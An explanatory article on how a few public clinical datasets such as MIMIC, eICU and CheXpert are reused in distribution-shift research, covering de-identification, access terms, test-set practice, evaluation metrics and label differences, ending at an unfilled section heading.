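# Reuse of public clinical datasets in distribution-shift research, and the risks of shared benchmarks

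## Open clinical datasets and how models are tested on them

An open clinical dataset is a collection of patient records or medical images that outside researchers can obtain after the hospital or its partners have removed the patients' identities. Researchers use these datasets to build models that predict, for example, whether a patient in intensive care will die or whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung. They also use them to test whether a model keeps working in another hospital or in later years. The data there will differ from the data the model learned from, a difference called distribution shift. Much of the medical research on distribution shift uses the same handful of datasets.

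### The main datasets

Three of the datasets hold patient records, mostly from intensive care. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes a public dataset of vital signs, laboratory results, medications, notes and survival for patients in the critical care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of about 365,000 people from the same hospital, which also covers emergency patients. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes about 200,000 stays pooled from 208 hospitals across the United States, all of which used a remote-monitoring service that Philips sells.

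The other four hold chest X-rays. MIMIC-CXR is again from Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*, identified patients who had an X-ray in the emergency department, then collected their images and the radiologists' reports. CheXpert comes from Stanford Hospital in California. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, labelled nearly all of its images with an automatic labeller, software that reads a radiology report and assigns disease labels to the image. For *PadChest*, Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) gathered images and Spanish-language reports at a hospital in Alicante, Spain. ChestX-ray14 comes from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a research hospital whose patients volunteer for clinical trials. Many of them had advanced lung disease, according to the NIH's announcement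 (2017).

### Removing identity

The standard for the American records is the Safe Harbor provision of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. It lists 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, locations and serial numbers, that a hospital must remove before the records count as de-identified. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works for tables and notes. Software replaces each patient's number with a random one and shifts all of that patient's dates by the same amount, which preserves the intervals between events. Two programs then scan the free text, and three underscores replace any word that either program flags as identifying.

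X-rays take more work to de-identify because the image itself, as well as the rest of the file, can contain identifying information. Many machines write text into the pixels, sometimes including the patient's name or date of birth. For MIMIC-CXR, Johnson and colleagues ran text recognition on every image, checked the results for patterns typical of names, numbers and dates, and blacked out suspected identifiers while leaving useful marks such as the image's orientation. Annotators then checked 6,900 images by hand and found no identifying information.

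Slightly more identifying information remained in the reports. The team annotated 2,238 reports by hand and found 9,778 identifying words. The software had missed eight, which the team then deleted. Six were names or initials of hospital staff and two were mistyped dates. If that sample is typical, roughly 800 such words remain in the full set of about 228,000 reports. They are few and mostly not about patients, but they help explain why a de-identified dataset may still come with rules.

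De-identification also removes information that would be useful for studying distribution shift. The date shift in MIMIC-CXR erases the season and day of the week, and the eICU team removed hospital names. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a standing conflict in medical imaging, because researchers need details such as demographics to check whether a model is robust and fair, but every added detail makes it easier to re-identify someone.

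### Open download and credentialed access

The NIH put its X-rays on a file-sharing site for anyone to download. In AuntMinnie's *NIH opens massive x-ray database to propel AI research* (2017), Ronald Summers, the NIH radiologist who spoke for the release, contrasted this open access with the restrictions on most large datasets.

PhysioNet, an archive run by a laboratory at MIT, hosts the MIMIC datasets and eICU. These are free too, but applicants must obtain credentials, complete a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement. Users promise not to try to identify any patient or institution, not to share access with anyone, to use the data only for lawful scientific research, and to publish their code if they publish their results.

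Because of these terms, *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* could not print images from MIMIC-CXR, its training dataset, and used similar X-rays from the NIH collection instead. Notices in PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026) show how access has tightened. Since July 2025 a US Justice Department rule has closed certain datasets to users in China, Russia and several other countries. In September 2025 PhysioNet reminded users that the ban on sharing data covers online language models, and strongly recommended running such models locally. In June 2026 it warned of significant delays in reviewing applications after staffing changes.

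### Training, validation and test sets

A model learns from a training set. Its developers usually build several versions and compare them on a validation set. Then they estimate how well the chosen version works on new cases by running it on a test set, which they kept out of both earlier steps.

CheXpert illustrates the sequence. Irvin and colleagues had to decide how to label findings when the radiologist's report sounded unsure. They trained models under five policies, such as counting all uncertain findings as present or all as absent, and compared them on 200 validation studies labelled by three radiologists. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, counting uncertain findings as present scored 0.858 and counting them as absent scored 0.811, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They chose the better policy for atelectasis and for each of four other conditions before testing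 the final model on 500 studies from 500 other patients. It then scored 0.85 for atelectasis.

Researchers should choose a model on validation data before testing it because the best of five validation scores is partly due to luck and tends to overstate the model's performance. The test score is free of that bias only as long as nobody has used the test cases to choose anything. This is one reason to keep test cases private, though that is hard to do once they have been published. In November 2022 the MIMIC-IV team withdrew 15,748 patients from the public files to serve as an internal test set, but anyone who had downloaded the previous version already had their data.

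A second problem is that the same patient can appear in both the training and the test data. MIMIC-CXR holds about three and a half studies per patient. If a developer splits the studies at random, one patient's March X-ray may land in the training set and their April X-ray in the test set, and the model can score well by recognising a pacemaker or a crooked spine. Keeping all of a patient's images in the same set prevents this and takes little effort, but people still skip it. On the data-sharing site Hugging Face, the user sthyland pointed out in *Split by patient and not study?* that many PadChest patients appeared in both the training and the validation data of a public challenge. The organisers, at Stanford, confirmed that they had not split by patient, and added that no PadChest reports were in the test set.

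An internal test uses held-back cases from the dataset the model trained on, while an external test uses data from another hospital, country or period. The eICU database can serve as an external test for models trained on MIMIC-III because the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-III did not take part in the eICU programme, as Pollard and colleagues note. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven kinds of model on each of the four X-ray datasets in turn, then tested every model on all four. Models performed substantially worse on the datasets they had not trained on.

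### Kinds of distribution shift

Here, *x* is the model's input and *y* is the label it should predict. Roughly speaking, three things can change between hospitals.

The mix of inputs *x* can change while the right answer for any given *x* stays the same. For example, a hospital with many bedridden patients takes more of its X-rays from front to back, often with a mobile machine. The heart looks larger in these images. Bustos and colleagues warn that a model trained on too few of them may mistake this effect for an enlarged heart.

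Prevalence, the share of cases that have the condition, can change even when the sick and the healthy each look the same as before. In MIMIC-IV, which covers a single hospital, patients died in hospital in 11.6% of intensive-care stays but in only 2.1% of all admissions, according to 2023 figures from Johnson and colleagues. If an alarm catches 80% of the patients who will die and wrongly flags 10% of those who will not, about half of its alarms are right at the first rate. At the second rate, only about one in seven is right, even though the alarm is just as good at telling the two groups apart.

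Finally, the relation between inputs and labels can change, so that the same *x* goes with a different *y*. For a model that predicts death, a new treatment changes this relation because patients with the same blood pressure and blood test results start to survive more often. Differences in labelling rules can also change it. Irvin and colleagues give the example of a report with the phrase "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air around the lung that makes it collapse). A crude rule that matches the word "exclude" records the condition as absent, while their labeller records it as uncertain. Two hospitals using these different rules would assign different labels to identical X-rays and reports.

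Hospitals rarely differ in just one of these ways. Rafferty and Rajan list simultaneous differences in patients, scanners, protocols and image processing among the public X-ray datasets. It still helps to distinguish the types of shift because they need different fixes. Adjusting the model's probabilities or its alarm threshold may be enough if only prevalence has changed, but a change in the relation itself requires new labels.

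### AUROC and AUPRC

Most of the studies report AUROC, AUPRC or both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) against recall (the share of positive cases that the model flags) as the threshold for flagging changes. Chance level is 0.5 for AUROC and equals the prevalence of positive cases for AUPRC.

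In a test set of ten X-rays, two from patients with a pneumothorax and eight from patients without, there are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. If a model ranks the sick patients first and fourth, the first ranks above all eight healthy patients and the other above six, so AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. AUPRC, by the usual stepwise calculation, is the average of the precision at each sick patient's rank. The precision is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth, so AUPRC is 0.75, against a chance level of 0.2.

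If we make the disease rarer by replacing each healthy patient with ten copies, the second sick patient drops from 4th place to 22nd. AUROC is 140/160, still 0.875. AUPRC falls to the average of 1/1 and 2/22, about 0.55, and chance level is 0.024. The model is the same, but a doctor working down its list now meets 20 false alarms instead of 2 before reaching the second sick patient.

A model can therefore have an excellent AUROC but a much lower AUPRC. On the CheXpert test set, Irvin and colleagues' model scored at least 0.9 on AUROC but 0.44 on AUPRC for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. Because AUPRC depends on prevalence, it can also be lower at one hospital than at another only because the first has fewer sick patients. Neither score involves choosing a threshold. Rafferty and Rajan object that AUROC therefore hides how many cases the model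 misses and how many false alarms it raises at the threshold a clinic actually uses, which is what the clinic most needs to know because a missed pneumonia and a needless course of antibiotics are very different mistakes.

### The case for sharing data

Testing on shared data is older than the current datasets. According to *Making Big Data Useful for Health Care*, research groups in the 1980s normally kept their data to themselves, but a team under Roger Mark in Boston recorded electrocardiograms, added over 100,000 annotations and gave the data away. Groups began to compete on the same recordings, and the database eventually became part of a federal requirement for evaluating commercial algorithms. Johnson and colleagues wanted MIMIC-CXR to serve the same purpose for X-rays and to be large enough to compare competing algorithms directly.

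Results can be compared directly only if everyone divides the data the same way, which is not always the case. According to the documentation of mednet, a software library, the training and validation lists the library takes from a 2018 study of ChestX-ray14 differ from those that came with the original images.

Shared data also make results easier to check. Anyone with access to MIMIC can rerun a published analysis, and the obligation to release code makes this practical. When a hospital tests a model on its own private records, outsiders cannot check the result this way, though the test may well be more relevant to patients.

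Open datasets also let more people do research. PhysioNet has more than 250,000 registered users from over 180 countries, and more than 49,000 articles have referred to its resources since 2001. Few of those users could have obtained a large hospital's records on their own, so much of this research, including much of the work that criticises open datasets, would not exist without them.

These are good reasons whether or not the hospitals in Boston and Stanford resemble others. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues point out that a dataset is always a proxy, and that a model that detects cancer well in one may not lead to earlier diagnoses or fewer deaths. A shared test set can show which of two models ranks a given collection of X-rays better, but it is harder to know when a good score on these datasets is evidence of how a model will perform at a new hospital.

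## Which datasets recur, and how often

Researchers have counted dataset use most carefully in intensive care. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies that built models to warn of a patient's deterioration. Only 84 of these (14.7%) included an external test, and 70 of the 84 (83.3%) used MIMIC, eICU or both. The evidence for chest X-rays is less complete, partly because it is hard to tell from a paper's references which data it used.

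### The intensive-care review

The team searched two bibliographic databases and a preprint server, first up to April 2022 and again up to December 2023. A paper had to match search terms for machine learning, intensive care and deterioration. The team checked for external testing by reading the papers rather than by using search terms, so the search did not favour studies that had done it. The search returned 6,517 records, or 5,016 without duplicates. At least two reviewers looked at each title and abstract, and the team then read 782 papers in full to select the 572.

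To be included, a model had to predict an event up to seven days ahead from structured, routinely collected records, which excluded models that read X-rays or doctors' notes. An external test had to use data from a geographically separate hospital that had contributed nothing to the model's development. Tests on later patients from the same hospital, which are external under a broader definition, did not qualify.

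MIMIC appeared in 60.1% of all the studies and in 79.8% of those with an external test. The difference is much larger for eICU, which appeared in 20.8% of all the studies and 58.3% of those with an external test. Of the 84 studies with an external test, 36 used only these two datasets, so one Boston hospital and one pool of American hospitals supplied both the training and the test data. Only seven of the 84 used no American data.

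The review's counts imply that about 19% of the studies that used MIMIC included an external test, compared with about 7% of those that did not. A team with only its own hospital's records can apply for MIMIC and run an external test that it could not otherwise run. Without the open datasets there would probably be fewer external tests, but it is hard to say how many fewer, because teams might have run some of them on other data.

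The concentration seems to be growing. The same team's earlier preprint, *Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2023), reports the results of their first search, which allows a comparison.

| | Search to April 2022 | Search to December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies included | 355 | 572 |
| With an external test | 39 (11.0%) | 84 (14.7%) |
| Of these, used MIMIC or eICU | 31 (79.5%) | 70 (83.3%) |
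| Of these, used no other data | 12 (30.8%) | 36 (42.9%) |

External testing became more common, but if the later count includes all the earlier studies, 24 of the 45 externally tested studies it added used only MIMIC and eICU.

### How far scores fell in external tests

The review also measured how much AUROC changed between the internal and the external test. All but two of the 84 studies reported it. A plain average of the changes would give a small, noisy study as much weight as a large one. It would also be odd to assume a single true change for all studies, since they predict different outcomes in different patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore used a random-effects model, a type of mixed-effects model, which splits each result into parts:

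observed change = average change + the study's own departure from that average + chance error

The model assumes that the departures follow a normal distribution. A standard formula gives the likely size of each study's chance error. Because a few studies reported extreme changes, the team used a Cauchy distribution for the errors, which tolerates outliers, so those studies affect the average less. They fitted the model with Bayesian methods, which give a credible interval. Given the model and its mild starting assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the average lies inside this interval.

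The modelled average change in AUROC was -0.037 (interval -0.052 to -0.027), or about four fewer correctly ranked pairs of patients in every hundred. Individual results ranged from a fall of 0.391 to a rise of 0.140. AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases, so the median fall was close to 0.05. This is somewhat worse than the modelled average, probably because the model gives less weight to extreme falls and noisy studies.

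In another 5.5% of cases, AUROC rose by more than 0.05. A model should not do notably better on patients from a new hospital than on patients like those it was trained on, so a large rise suggests that the new patients were easier to classify. The team recommends also training a model on the new hospital's data alone to estimate the highest score possible there.

Based on earlier work, the team had expected a larger fall in AUROC than 0.037, but they give reasons for caution. One is that AUROC may not reflect how much a model's usefulness has declined. In a 2019 PhysioNet challenge on predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, AUROC also fell only mildly at a new hospital. But on the organisers' second score, which rewarded warnings given between 12 hours before and 3 hours after the onset of sepsis, the models did worse there than making no predictions at all. Another reason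 is that teams that run external tests may have built their models with other hospitals in mind, so the fall could be larger among the 488 studies without an external test.

The team's main caution is that researchers worldwide are largely judging models by how well they work on patients from one American hospital, because almost 80% of the studies with an external test used MIMIC. Only 14 studies used neither MIMIC nor eICU, too few for the team to find out whether the choice of dataset affects the result. The figure of -0.037 is therefore mostly an estimate of what happens when models move into, out of or between these two datasets. How well it describes a move from, say, Munich to Hamburg is unknown. The team recommends choosing test data that match the intended use, such as German data for a model meant for Germany, rather than data that are easy to get.

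### Other counts of MIMIC and eICU

Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025) used broader criteria in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*. They included any AI application for adult intensive care, among them image analysis and language models, and searched for studies from July 2020 to June 2024. Of the 1,215 studies that developed a model, 562 (46%) used a version of MIMIC, 447 (37%) used the participating hospital's own data and 78 (6%) used eICU.

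The MIMIC share is lower than the 60% in the narrower review, as expected when studies of images and video are included. The eICU share is also lower, at 6% compared with 21% in the narrower review. This gap is harder to explain, but the two teams may have counted differently. Of the 49 studies in the narrower review that had an external test and used eICU, 28 used it only for that test, and a count that focuses on development data would miss them.

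MIMIC remains common in studies that use newer methods such as generative AI. *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine*, a review of 22 studies, found that ten used MIMIC, more than used any other dataset.

The available data may also influence which questions researchers ask. Short-term mortality was the target in 57.5% of the studies that Rockenschaub and colleagues reviewed. Death is well defined and hospitals record it reliably, so it is a convenient label to take from old records. Berkhout and colleagues found 25 studies in which a model was integrated into a clinical setting, but none of these predicted mortality, and 13 analysed videos or images. This suggests that the models people build on shared records are mostly not the ones used in patient care. It does not prove that MIMIC steered anyone towards the wrong problem, since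 hospitals may have other reasons to prefer image analysis.

Public data are less dominant outside intensive care. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, searched about 2,600 papers on AI in healthcare from 2018 to 2024 for the names of well-known public datasets. Overall, private data accounted for roughly 65 to 75% of use. About 60 to 70% of papers at three specialist conferences used public data, compared with 25% of papers from PubMed, the general index of medical literature. MIMIC was the dataset named most often, and over 28% of recent papers at one of the conferences, ML4H, used it.

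Wu and colleagues checked their search for dataset names by reading 30 papers themselves. Half of the 30 used public data. The search had found nine of those fifteen papers and wrongly flagged one other. It missed the remaining six partly because some datasets were not on the list of famous names. The method therefore understates the use of public data as a whole, but it probably overstates how concentrated that use is, because it can only find datasets on the list.

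### Counting datasets in medical imaging

The most detailed attempt to count dataset use in imaging is *[Citation needed] Data usage and citation practices in medical imaging conferences* (2024), by Sourget, Akkoç and colleagues. They searched for 20 public datasets in 4,835 papers published between 2013 and 2023 at MICCAI and MIDL, two conferences on medical image analysis. Their software recorded a dataset as cited if the reference list included the paper that introduced it, and as mentioned if its name or web address appeared where authors normally describe what they used, such as the methods, the results, a table caption or a footnote. A name in the related-work section or the discussion did not count as a mention.

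A few datasets received most of the attention. BraTS, a collection of brain tumour scans, received far more than any other, and CheXpert was among those gaining attention fastest. PadChest came out at about the same time as CheXpert but received almost none. Sourget and colleagues suspect that popular datasets attract more users because they are popular.

Comparing citations with mentions shows why citation counts are a poor measure of use. For almost every dataset and conference, more than a quarter of the papers in which a dataset appeared only cited it. Many of these papers probably did not use the data. An author might cite the paper behind ChestX-ray14 in the introduction as an example of earlier work, then train on a different dataset. About a tenth of appearances were mentions without a citation, usually by authors who had used the data and given only a name or a link. Citation counts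 include the first group and miss the second, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The errors may also differ between datasets.

The first figure is probably too high, because the software could not obtain the full text of 2,237 papers and searched only their abstracts for mentions. Of the 233 papers in the citation-only group, 132 lacked a full text, and some of these may well have used the dataset. The team picked the 20 datasets from surveys and its own knowledge, and preferred ones that already had some citations and a distinctive name, so a little-known dataset could not have appeared in the results however many people used it.

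The count does not distinguish between versions of a dataset, and datasets with different names can include the same patients, as MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV do. Some collections also repackage images from older ones, so a researcher can use an old dataset without naming it. *Dataset Collections* (2026) compared public 3D scans using perceptual hashes, which are short codes computed from an image's appearance so that copies can be matched, and found widespread reuse across datasets.

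Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' living review, a database meant to grow as researchers contribute, records more than citations. It links datasets to later work and labels each link by what that work did with the data, such as using it, extending it or merely introducing it. The first version covers 16 datasets and 24 pieces of related work, such as added labels or evidence of errors. The review would eventually make it possible to count actual use, but so far it is a demonstration and gives no totals. Both teams favour a simpler remedy, in which journals and conferences require each paper to include a section stating which data it used.

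None of this gives a figure for imaging comparable to the 83.3%. CheXpert is clearly popular, and PadChest clearly was not at these two conferences, but the share of X-ray distribution-shift research that uses each dataset is still uncertain.

### Datasets in shift and monitoring studies

Research on drift monitors, which raise an alarm when a deployed model's inputs or outputs change, uses some of the same datasets. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct the decline of medical AI systems, lists MIMIC-IV and MIMIC-CXR among the datasets for monitoring research. It also describes two benchmarks, WILDS, which covers many kinds of shift, and Wild-Time, which covers change over time.

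Three recent papers address different problems in distribution shift. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) studies how hospitals can choose partners for joint model training, and uses MIMIC-IV as evidence that patients' vital signs drift. *CFD-Guided Detection of Concept Drift in Multimodal Physiologic Signals* (2026) aims to distinguish harmless from harmful changes in heart and breathing signals. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tests a monitor meant to detect failures before the correct answers are known.

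The table lists these alongside the two benchmarks and the X-ray comparison by Rafferty and Rajan. The six are examples, not a random sample, so they don't show how common each dataset is in the field.

| Work | Datasets | Where the shift comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) | MIMIC-IV | Real change between 2008–2010 and 2020–2022 |
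| *CFD-Guided Detection of Concept Drift in Multimodal Physiologic Signals* (2026) | PTB-XL, BIDMC, MIMIC | Artificial disturbances added to the signals |
| *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) | Camelyon17, CIFAR-10/10.1 and a dataset called IM, among others | Different hospitals, a remade test set, different periods |
| Rafferty and Rajan (2025) | MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, PadChest, ChestX-ray14 | Different hospitals |
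| Wild-Time benchmark | MIMIC-IV and four others | Real change over time |
| WILDS benchmark | Camelyon17 and others | Different hospitals, among other sources |

Four of the six rows contain a version of MIMIC. The second row is less varied than it looks, because BIDMC is Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the hospital that MIMIC comes from. Camelyon17, a set of lymph node slides from several hospitals, appears twice because the 2025 monitoring paper took it from WILDS. Datasets often become standard when someone includes them in a benchmark and later teams adopt the whole benchmark. The monitoring paper also shows that monitoring research can be done without MIMIC, though one of the datasets it uses instead, CIFAR-10, consists of small everyday photographs rather than medical data.

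### Why the same datasets return

The most obvious reason some datasets recur is that access to them is cheap. *The Power of Data Communities* (McCullum, Armengol de la Hoz and colleagues, 2025) compares MIMIC, which is free, with three other large health datasets. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on 500,000 people, charges fees that depend on the data requested. All of Us, an American programme, charges for registration, storage and computing, and verifies a US identity document. OpenSAFELY, which covers more than 58 million English patient records, limits access to pilot users, who see only simulated data while their code runs remotely on the real records.

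By the same paper's count, MIMIC had received about 450 citations per million dollars of funding, against 14 for UK Biobank. I would not rely on this ratio, because it counts citations, with all the faults just described, and a project that recruits volunteers and collects genetic data will cost more than one that reuses hospital records. Several of the paper's authors also belong to the MIT laboratory that built MIMIC. Still, MIMIC does seem to have become popular on a small budget, and McCullum and colleagues credit the people around it as much as the data. Since 2014, their network has held 46 datathons in 21 countries, at which clinicians and programmers work on a shared dataset.

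Free access only partly explains why some datasets recur, because neglected datasets are often free too. Older datasets are also easier to use because code for them already exists. Before raw hospital records can be used, someone has to choose the patients, deal with missing values and convert thousands of measurements to a common format. Others have already done this for MIMIC. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025) cites several sets of benchmark tasks, a version of MIMIC in a widely used standard format, and MIMIC-Extract, a program that prepares MIMIC-III for machine learning. A newcomer can have a first model running in days and compare it with published results, and would give up both advantages by switching to an unfamiliar dataset.

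Larger datasets are also more attractive for reuse, particularly in studies of rare outcomes. McCullum and colleagues left two European intensive-care databases out of their comparison partly because they cover fewer patients. Some imaging datasets also contain information that is hard to find elsewhere. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite a survey of 23 chest X-ray datasets in which only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert recorded patients' self-reported race. Researchers studying whether an X-ray model treats racial groups equally therefore have very few other datasets to use.

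Reviewers' expectations probably matter, though the evidence is indirect. If most papers at a conference use public data, a referee can reasonably ask how a new method does on the usual dataset, and an author who expects the question will run that test first. Citations may be another incentive. Wu and colleagues found that papers with both public data and shared code received on average 110% more citations than papers with neither. This correlation may arise because stronger research groups do both more often, but it could still encourage an ambitious doctoral student to do the same.

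Researchers also reuse the same datasets because they have few alternatives. Hospitals are reluctant to share data because they worry about privacy and security. Even when they are willing, their record systems differ and the same measurement may have different names or units, so combining data takes months of work. Rockenschaub and colleagues find it unsurprising that external tests rely on the few datasets that are readily accessible.

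New datasets from other countries have so far seen little use. In the review's first search, two public intensive-care databases, AmsterdamUMCdb from the Netherlands and HiRID from Switzerland, each appeared in two of the 39 studies with an external test. By the end of 2023 there were 84 such studies, of which seven used AmsterdamUMCdb, three used HiRID and 67 used MIMIC. PadChest, a large, free European chest X-ray dataset, has been available since 2019 but is nearly absent from the conference papers. Sourget and colleagues suggest that updates or a public competition may explain why some datasets become widely used. Language could also be a factor, since PadChest's reports are in Spanish. VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection released in 2020, has labels from radiologists rather than software, which ought to make it attractive for external tests, but older datasets have a head start on it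 too.

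## How country, hospital, patients and labels differ between datasets

MIMIC-IV, eICU and the four chest X-ray datasets differ in their patients, the kind of care they cover, and how people or software produced their labels.

| Dataset | Country and hospital | Years | Size | Patients | Care setting | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | US, Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 2011–2016 | 377,110 images | 65,379 | Patients with at least one X-ray in the emergency department | Automatic, from English reports |
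| CheXpert | US, Stanford Hospital | 2002–2017 | 224,316 images | 65,240 | Inpatients and outpatients | Automatic, from English reports; radiologists for the validation and test sets |
| ChestX-ray14 | US, NIH Clinical Center | 1992–2015 | 112,120 images | 30,805 | Research hospital | Automatic, from English reports |
| PadChest | Spain, Hospital San Juan, Alicante | 2009–2017 | 160,868 images | about 67,000 | All chest X-rays the hospital's radiologists reported | Physicians for 27% of reports, a neural network for the rest |
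| MIMIC-IV | US, Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 2008–2022 | about 94,000 intensive-care stays | about 365,000, most never in intensive care | Intensive care, wards and emergency department | Recorded events such as death; billing codes from after discharge |
| eICU | US, 208 hospitals | 2014–2015 | about 200,000 stays | about 139,000 | Intensive care | Recorded events such as death |

Johnson and colleagues selected the patients in MIMIC-CXR through the emergency department, then added all the other chest X-rays those patients had at the hospital between 2011 and 2016. *MIMIC-CXR Database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024) gives the same rule for the current release. Some papers, including the one by Rafferty and Rajan, describe MIMIC-CXR as intensive-care data, which contradicts its documentation. Some of the images do come from intensive care, but about 66% belong to the standard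 examination, with a side view and a back-to-front (PA) view, for which patients normally stand. Another 33% come from portable machines, which staff bring to patients who cannot stand.

Patient counts vary slightly between sources. MIT's online guide lists 64,588 patients for MIMIC-CXR, about 800 fewer than the original paper. *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?* (Pooch, Ballester and Barros, 2019) gives 32,717 patients for ChestX-ray14, but Bustos and colleagues give that figure for its predecessor, the dataset introduced in *ChestX-ray8* (2017). Differences this small would hardly change a model's score.

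### Patients and prevalence

The patients differ in more important ways. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tabulates age, sex and prevalence for six X-ray datasets, including these four.

| Share of the dataset (%) | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 55 | 55 | 24 | 61 |
| Female | 48 | 41 | 44 | 50 |
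| No finding | 39.8 | 10.0 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 20.0 | 38.6 | 11.9 | 5.9 |
| Pneumothorax | 3.4 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 14.9 | 12.1 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

Pneumothorax is 29 times as common in CheXpert as in PadChest. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert have almost the same age profile but differ in racial makeup. Black patients make up 15.6% of MIMIC-CXR and 5.4% of CheXpert, while Asian patients make up 3.1% of MIMIC-CXR and 10.5% of CheXpert.

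Some of the differences in prevalence probably come from labelling. More than half of ChestX-ray14 is labelled "No Finding", although many NIH patients had advanced lung disease, while the Stanford figure is only 10%. The CheXpert labeller does not assign "No Finding" if the report mentions a disease on its list as even a possibility, which would lower the Stanford figure.

### How software labels an X-ray

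The automatic labeller that Irvin and colleagues wrote for CheXpert, which also supplies labels for MIMIC-CXR, works in three steps:

1. It searches the report's summary for phrases that radiologists had listed for each condition.
2. It checks each mention against rules for doubt, then for negation, then for doubt again. A mention that matches no rule counts as present.
3. It combines the mentions. One positive mention makes the label positive, and an uncertain mention counts only if no positive one exists.

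The default in step 2 has a cost, because any negation the rules fail to recognise becomes a disease.

Irvin and colleagues tested their CheXpert labeller and the NIH's on 1,000 Stanford reports that two radiologists had labelled by hand. They scored both with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. The CheXpert labeller scored 0.833 at detecting that a report ruled out atelectasis, and the NIH labeller scored 0.526. For cardiomegaly, the scores were 0.909 and 0.000. The NIH labeller scored 0.167 at detecting uncertainty about a pneumothorax, against 0.762 for the CheXpert labeller. The comparison favours the CheXpert labeller somewhat, since its developers wrote the rules for Stanford's reports. It also measures only how accurately the software extracts findings from a report, and the report itself may be wrong about the patient.

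Physicians labelled 27% of the PadChest reports by hand, and the team trained a neural network on those labels to label the rest. The network reached an F1 of 0.93 on separate reports. Bustos and colleagues also separated findings, which are visible in the image, from diagnoses such as pneumonia, which also depend on symptoms and laboratory tests. Irvin and colleagues acknowledge that pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis but included it as a label for images that suggest an infection. The pneumonia label may therefore mean somewhat different things in the Alicante and Stanford datasets.

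### Label harmonisation

Before anyone can test a Stanford model in Alicante, the two datasets need a common list of labels. Mapping each dataset's labels to such a list is called label harmonisation. Rafferty and Rajan did it as follows:

1. They chose six labels that all four datasets could supply: no finding, pneumonia, pneumothorax, cardiomegaly, lung cancer and pleural effusion.
2. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR already share a label list, so most labels carried over unchanged. "Lung Lesion" became "Lung Cancer", on a radiologist's advice.
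3. In ChestX-ray14, "Mass" and "Nodule" together became "Lung Cancer".
4. PadChest links its Spanish terms to a standard medical vocabulary, which they used to match "Neumonía" to pneumonia, for example. "Normal" became "No Finding", and any label containing "Mass" or "Nodule" became "Lung Cancer".
5. They dropped labels too vague to match, such as "Infiltration" in ChestX-ray14 and "Opacidad" in PadChest.
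6. Where an image had both "No Finding" and a disease, they kept the disease.

Each of these choices affects the comparison. A lung nodule can be a harmless scar, so a model that finds "lung cancer" under this scheme is detecting many kinds of spots, some of them harmless. Pooch and colleagues merged the same two ChestX-ray14 labels but called the result "Lesion", which does not imply cancer.

Researchers who drop a vague label must decide what to do with its images. A radiologist may write "infiltration" where a colleague would write "pneumonia". If the "infiltration" images stay in the test set as negatives for pneumonia, a model that flags pneumonia in them may be marked wrong for a correct answer. Removing them makes the test easier, because many of the difficult cases are removed too.

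PadChest's "Normal" and ChestX-ray14's "No Finding" also differ somewhat in meaning. PadChest distinguishes 174 findings, any of which could make an image abnormal, while "No Finding" means only that none of ChestX-ray14's 14 diseases was found.

The largest effect may come from uncertain labels. In CheXpert's training data, 2.4% of studies are positive for pneumonia and another 8.3% are uncertain. Counting the uncertain ones as positive would more than quadruple the prevalence. Pooch and colleagues counted them as negative, so about three quarters of the studies in which the radiologist saw or suspected pneumonia were labelled as not having it.

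Rafferty and Rajan used only PA images, because conditions look different in other positions. Fluid around the lung, for example, collects at the bottom with a curved upper edge when a patient stands, but spreads into a diffuse haze when the patient lies down. Using only PA images removes this difference but also excludes many of the sickest patients, who cannot stand for one.

### Two radiologists check the labels

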